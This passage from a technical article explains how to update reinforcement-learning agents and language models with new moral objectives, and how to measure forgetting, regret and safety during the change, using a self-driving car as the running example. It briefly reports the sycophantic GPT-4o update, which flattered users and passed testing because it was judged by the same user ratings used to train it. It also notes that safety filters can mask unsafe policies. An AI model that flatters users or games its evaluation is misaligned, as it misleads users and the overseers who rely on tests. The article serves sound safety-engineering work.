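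The researchers used four main rewards. The selfish reward is the agent's own points, and the utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The deontological reward, named after the branch of ethics concerned with duties, subtracts a penalty ξ if the agent defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. The fourth combines the selfish reward with that penalty. The table shows what the agent earns if its opponent cooperated in the previous round and cooperates again.

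| Reward | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 3 | 4 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | −ξ |
| Selfish plus deontological | 3 | 4 − ξ |

In this single round, the combined reward favours cooperation if ξ is greater than 1.

In the experiments closest to updating a deployed agent, Tennant and colleagues trained a language model on a selfish reward for the first half of the run and on a moral reward for the second. They report that moral training could make the model abandon the selfish strategy, and that some moral strategies carried over to other simple games. They use "unlearning" to mean giving principles a new priority rather than deleting knowledge, so the selfish strategy may still be recoverable.

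The moral reward replaced the selfish one in these runs, so they don't show that an agent can add a value and keep pursuing its old objective. The combined reward includes both objectives, but the agent trained on it from the start. A more relevant experiment would begin with the selfish reward, switch to the combined one, and check how many points the agent still earned without breaking the rule. The deontological reward could also help show what the agent retains. When the opponent has just defected, both moves earn 0, so the agent's choice must come from earlier training or from what it learned in other situations.

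*MoralReason* (2025) questions how far the moral strategies generalise, because the training and test games were so similar. It is also much easier to score whether a model follows a rule about defecting in a game with two moves than whether it is honest in an open conversation, where developers usually have to rely on a learned reward model.

### What carries over from small agents

The main lesson about replay seems to hold in language models, where DER protected safety far better than EWC. EWC still helped in the summarisation experiment, where adding it to PPO halved the loss from 0.08 to 0.04. But the best material to replay may be different, because a language model can write new answers to old prompts, while a small agent usually replays its old actions. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replaying the model's own outputs improved backward transfer from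 −13.93 to −0.65 with a replay budget of 10%. With a budget of 1% it was −2.29, which is 46% closer to zero than with ordinary replay. A developer should therefore keep the old prompts and the means of scoring answers to them, as well as the old answers.

Nijjer found that an agent can lose a skill while keeping the knowledge behind it. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes a similar finding, in which some of the apparent forgetting was recoverable because the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented this loss.

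By contrast, on-policy reinforcement learning alone does not reliably keep a small agent from forgetting. Nolle and colleagues trained a simulated car with PPO, an on-policy method, and it lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking after the first change of task. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large robot models retained earlier tasks only with a combination of on-policy learning, extensive pre-training and LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen. A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests why pre-training matters. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. When the policy had one peak, learning the new task moved that peak away from the old knowledge, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training. When the policy had two peaks,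 training could move one and leave the other in place, although this failed if the new task was too far away.

These language model experiments combine all the rewards into one number before the model learns from them, so they have no equivalent of the methods that keep a separate value estimate for each objective. Developers can still record how each answer scores on each objective, as the car's designers should for each journey.

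Unlike most small agents, language models follow written instructions, so a developer can describe a new value in a sentence and see how far the model complies before changing any parameters. OpenAI reduced much of the sycophancy within hours by editing the system prompt, before it had restored the old model. The nearest equivalent among small agents is the conditioned network of Abels and colleagues, which takes the objective weights as an input but can respond only to objectives it trained on.

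## Testing what survived and releasing the changed agent

Whichever learning method the designers choose, they have to check that the updated car still meets its old objectives. They need to record how well the car performs before the update so that they can measure any loss afterward.

1. Save the old agent with everything its policy depends on, including its maps or networks, reward model and objective weights.
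2. Switch off learning and exploration, run the old agent on a fixed set of test journeys, and record a separate score for each objective, including the new one.
3. Change the reward and train the agent.
4. Freeze the updated agent, again with no learning and no exploration.
5. Run it on the same journeys and record its score on each old objective, on the new objective and on the weighted total.
6. Train a fresh agent from scratch on the full set of objectives and test it in the same way.

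The scores from step 2 are the baseline. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which adapts robot policies to a series of tasks, likewise measures retention as the change from the frozen original policy's scores. Comparing against the original policy covers abilities that were never a separate stage of training, such as parking. Step 4 matters because an agent that is still learning can relearn an old objective during the test. The published Q-SOM experiments left this step out.

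### Four measures

Let p(i, j) be the frozen agent's score on objective j after training stage i, on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual definitions for a sequence of N stages, each of which adds one task. With objectives in place of tasks, they are

average performance after stage i: A(i) = (1 / i) × Σ_{j ≤ i} p(i, j)

backward transfer: BWT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ_{j < N} [p(N, j) − p(j, j)]

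forward transfer to objective i: FT(i) = (L(i) − L₀(i)) / (1 − L₀(i))

L(i) is the agent's average score on objective i throughout its training on that objective, and L₀(i) is the same average for an agent that starts from scratch. If the updated car averages 0.70 on the environment objective during training and a fresh car averages 0.60, forward transfer is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, which means the old skills helped the car learn the new objective faster.

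Hypervolume applies to agents that offer a choice of policies. If V is the set of return vectors on offer and z₀ is a reference point that stands for very poor returns, then

HV(V) = volume of {z : z is better than z₀ and worse than some v in V, on every objective}

In the earlier example, the smooth, balanced and frugal policies score (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) for comfort and the environment. With a reference point of (0, 0), they cover an area of 9 + 12 + 5 = 26. Suppose an update improves the balanced policy to (5, 6) but loses the smooth one. The area rises to 9 + 24 = 33, even though the best available comfort score drops from 9 to 5.

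Adding an objective also changes the units of hypervolume, for example from area to volume when going from two objectives to three. Designers should therefore compute it on the old objectives alone, before and after the update. Li and colleagues did this to measure backward transfer for CORe3.

### An average that hides a collapse

In this invented example, a car learns to leave cyclists enough room, then to keep its passengers comfortable, and then to limit its environmental impact. The last column averages only the objectives the car has trained on so far.

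| After adding | Cyclists | Comfort | Environment | Average so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclists | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Comfort | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Environment | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The average rises at every stage, even though the score for cyclists drops by 0.30, ending at 0.40. Backward transfer is only −0.02 because it averages that loss with a 0.26 gain in comfort. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) criticises such measures for mixing the erosion of old knowledge with the improvement of old skills through new learning. The survey's separate forgetting score counts every gain as zero, which gives 0.15 here.

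The sign of backward transfer depends on the formula. Deschamps and colleagues average the changes after every stage rather than only after the last, which gives +0.01 for the same table. Li and colleagues also average over stages but divide each change by the original score, which gives +0.05. Designers should publish the whole table and set a separate limit for each moral objective.

A single objective's score can hide losses in the same way. A car that passes 80 of 100 test junctions both before and after an update may have learned to handle ten of them and forgotten how to handle ten others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions that flip from right to wrong separately from those that flip from wrong to right. Separating the car's results this way would let testers check whether the junctions it newly fails share a feature,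 such as a cycle lane.

Deschamps and colleagues warn that the standard measures can also make an agent that has stopped learning look good. Backward transfer was near zero both for their stuck fruit-tree agents and for four-room agents that were still learning. The stuck agents' forward transfer was positive because the paper defines it as the average utility on preferences the agent has not trained on yet, and utility is never negative. The running average of utility gives earlier preferences more weight. In a sequence of 20, the first counts 20 times and the last once, so an agent stuck on a good answer to the first few gets an inflated score.

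The most useful clue was the score on a large set of other preferences. With soft masking, this score averaged 0.642 over training in the four-room simulation and ended at 0.768. In the fruit tree, the average and final scores were both 0.270. Deschamps and colleagues recommend several additional measures. Plotting each objective's score after every stage is one that takes little effort, and it made the stuck agents easy to spot.

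### Forgetting or a justified trade-off

A lower score on an old objective may be an intended result of the new weights. At the speed bump, the new weights make coasting the better choice, which lowers comfort from 2.1 to 1.4. Suppose the updated car coasts, but so clumsily that it scores only 1.1 for comfort, while its other scores are as expected.

| Car | Comfort | Total, new weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
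| Old car, braking | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| Fresh car, trained on all four objectives | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| Updated car | 1.1 | 0.68 |

As in the test proposed for Q-SOM, the fresh car's drop of 0.7 estimates how much the new objective itself reduces comfort. The updated car lost another 0.3 with no overall benefit, since its total is lower than the fresh car's. If its environmental score had been 1 instead of 0.5, its total would have been 0.78, and the extra loss of comfort would have been reasonable.

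Designers can also restore the old weights. A network that takes the weights as an input needs no retraining for this. With the environment at zero and the other weights back at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the car should brake at the bump and score 2.1 for comfort again. For other agents, designers can retrain a copy on the old reward and count how many steps it needs to regain its old score, compared with a fresh agent. The two tests together separate four cases:

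| Total under the new weights | Old score under the old weights | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the fresh agent | Returns | A justified trade-off |
| Matches the fresh agent | Does not return | The agent lost a skill that the new weights don't call for |
| Below the fresh agent | Returns | The agent kept its skills but hasn't finished learning the new trade-off |
| Below the fresh agent | Does not return | Harmful forgetting |

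The lost skill in the second row is easy to overlook because it causes no trouble until the weights change again or the car has to brake gently for some other reason.

Results vary between training runs, so designers need to train more than one fresh agent. Each also needs plenty of training time. *ProgAgent* (2026) treats an agent retrained on all past data as an idealised upper limit, but a fresh agent with a short training budget can fall well below that limit. In the Ant test, one scored well below CORe3. Fresh agents also need a reward for every old objective, so if the comfort sensor has failed, designers can train them only in a simulator or on predicted rewards.

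Neither test checks whether the new weights are correct. If those weights make it worthwhile to pass cyclists too closely, a fresh car will do so too, and the drop from 0.70 to 0.40 will look justified in the comparison. Designers who find that outcome unacceptable should set a minimum for cyclists before seeing any results.

### What the agent loses while it adapts

The tests above compare frozen agents. If the car keeps learning on the road, its passengers also experience any losses that occur between the versions tested. Meinert and colleagues describe a *stability gap*, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during a change and then recovers. If comfort falls from 0.80 to 0.30 and climbs back to 0.78, comparing the first and last scores shows a loss of only 0.02. For this reason, *ACCRUE* (2026), a method for training robot models continually, uses a second measure that averages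 the loss over all later stages.

Theorists measure the total loss as *dynamic regret*. For each episode m, they take the best return any policy could expect under that episode's rewards, V*(m), and subtract what the agent's policy could expect, V(m):

regret = Σ_m [V*(m) − V(m)]

The best policy can differ from one episode to the next, so a car that has mastered the old reward may start to accumulate regret as soon as the reward changes. How much depends on the *variation budget*, the total amount by which the problem changes. For rewards, it is

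Δ_r = Σ_m Σ_h max_{s, a} |r_{m+1, h}(s, a) − r_{m, h}(s, a)|

where h numbers the steps within an episode. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, prove that an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB, which erases its memory on a calculated schedule, keeps regret below roughly

(S × A × Δ)^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, T is the total number of steps, and Δ covers changes in both rewards and dynamics. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since the lower bound differs only in having H^(2/3) in place of H. The results assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length and a single reward between 0 and 1. RestartQ-UCB has to know Δ in advance. A second version does not, but its bound has an extra term.

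Because of the cube root, a change eight times as large only doubles the bound. But the guarantee is weak even for small problems. With 100 states, 3 actions and trips of 10 steps, a new objective that changes the reward once, by up to 0.2 at each step, gives Δ = 10 × 0.2 = 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss per step is then 10 × (600 / T)^(1/3). After 600,000 steps this equals 1, the largest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes 600 million steps. A single announced change should be much easier than the worst case, since the designers know when to restart. Low regret also doesn't imply retention, because regret doesn't measure comfort if comfort has dropped out of the reward.

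Restarting from nothing discards what the agent has learned. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show that when only the reward changes, no optimal Q-value can move by more than Δ_r, which is 2 in the example. RestartQ-UCB resets every estimate to the highest possible value, which is 10 at the first step of a trip, so that the agent will try everything again. A partial restart instead adds 2 to each old estimate, so a value of 4 becomes 6. This keeps most of the old ranking and leaves room for improvement. Using partial restarts and restarts triggered by falling rewards, Nonaka and colleagues cut regret by 74% and 91% in two small test environments.

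Updating the agent can also take a lot of computation. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) considers an agent that has already solved its problem when one action in one state changes slightly. It proves that, in the worst case, keeping even a rough estimate of the best achievable return takes time nearly proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps, for each change. With a million states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion operations, which is close to starting again. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles that is stronger than P ≠ NP.

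They say in the abstract that the result also applies to changed rewards, but the hard cases in the proof keep the rewards fixed and change only where actions lead. The result is therefore a less direct warning about new objectives than it first appears. It also assumes an explicit list of states, and whether it holds for neural networks remains open.

Adding a new action, such as letting the car coast, takes far less computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the number of states, because an extra option can only raise the value of a state. But a new moral objective usually alters the reward for existing actions, often in most states at once. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest exploring further after a change and restarting from scratch once that stops helping. Designers should plan for a restart.

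### Safety while the agent is learning

Some objectives must not lapse even briefly. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) define the problem as maximising the current reward under two conditions. The agent's performance on each earlier task must fall no more than a tolerance ε below its former best, and its expected safety cost must stay below a limit on every task, including the current one. They assume that the agent knows when the task changes and that occasional violations are acceptable.

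Researchers tested eight algorithms on three simulated robots. A running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The arm's tasks come closest to a change of objective, because its reward changed while the rule about the mug stayed the same.

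The comparison included ordinary PPO, safe methods such as CPO and CPPO-PID, which limit the expected cost, and PPO with EWC, which protects important parameters. The researchers' own Safe EWC adds a safety penalty to the last of these by training on

reward − 5 × safety cost

In the table, forgetting is the drop in performance between when the agent leaves a task and when it returns to it, as a share of the range of scores. The figures are averages over five runs.

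| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
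| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

On the cheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost of all the methods and forgot little. On the arm, no method managed all three of staying safe, succeeding at the task and retaining its skills. CPPO-PID had the best forgetting score there only because it had learned almost nothing. Safety costs on the arm also varied enormously between runs, so small differences in them mean little.

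The most relevant finding for a new objective is that violations under CPO spiked when the task changed. The arm tipped the mug more often after it moved from the tap to the button, and again when the button task came up a second time, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Safe EWC avoided these spikes but rarely completed the task. A car that learns a new objective on the road could likewise be most dangerous just after the update.

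Two variations failed to improve safety. One protected parameters less if they had been involved in unsafe behaviour, which often reduced forgetting but did not reliably reduce violations. The other added the safety cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Its published results match those of PPO with EWC to the last decimal, so the added cost probably had no effect. A measured cost is a constant in the loss, and adding a constant doesn't change how training updates the parameters. Coursey and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty was too weak.

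*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a way to guarantee that an agent keeps following rules that must never be broken. Designers first list the forbidden actions in each state. The algorithm then calculates a range for every network parameter, such that the agent picks a permitted action in every listed state as long as all parameters stay within their ranges. If later training moves a parameter out of its range, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. EWC can't guarantee this, because a large enough reward outweighs its penalty.

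Researchers have tested the guarantee only in small grid worlds. It requires an agent that always takes its top-ranked action, and the ranges it can certify get narrower as networks get deeper. It suits a rule such as "never pass a cyclist within a metre" better than a matter of degree such as comfort. The ranges may also be too narrow for the agent to learn the new objective.

Designers can also add a filter that blocks unsafe actions while the car drives. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a filter can hide forgetting, since the policy may have become unsafe while the filter blocks the actions that would reveal it. Designers should leave the filter on when the car is on the road but switch it off for tests in the simulator.

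### Releasing the updated car

Given these results, the safest course is to train the car offline and release it with learning switched off. The release steps below are a judgement based on the failures described so far, and no experiment has tested them together.

| Step | What the designers do | Signs of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluation | Run the old, updated and fresh agents on the same simulated journeys, without a safety filter | An old objective falls below its minimum, the total is lower than the fresh agent's, newly failed journeys resemble one another, or behaviour has hardly changed |
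| Limited rollout | Put the frozen update in a few cars and keep the old agent in others on similar routes | Scores are worse than in the simulator, the safety filter steps in more often, or passengers complain about something no score covers |
| Return to the saved agent | Switch back as soon as any score crosses a limit agreed in advance | The saved agent scores lower than it used to, a component is missing, or switching takes too long |

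Offline evaluation needs a simulator because the old car's logs cover only what the old car did. The test journeys should include rare conditions such as snow, which may not occur during a few weeks of rollout. At least one test should be independent of the new reward. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in testing partly because OpenAI judged it by the same kind of user ratings used to train it.

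A limited rollout can miss rare failures. If a fault occurs on 1% of trips, there is still a 5% chance that it won't appear in 300 trips. Ruling out a fault that occurs on one trip in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 fault-free trips. For serious but rare harms, the designers have to rely mainly on the simulator and the filter.

The designers should practise restoring the saved agent before they need to. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, which would be too long to leave a car on the road if it passes cyclists too closely. The saved agent can also go out of date. If the cars have been fitted with softer brakes since it was saved, it will misjudge its stopping distance, so the designers should rerun its tests whenever the hardware changes. Restoring it also removes the new objective, so the car will brake at every bump again until the designers have a better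 update.
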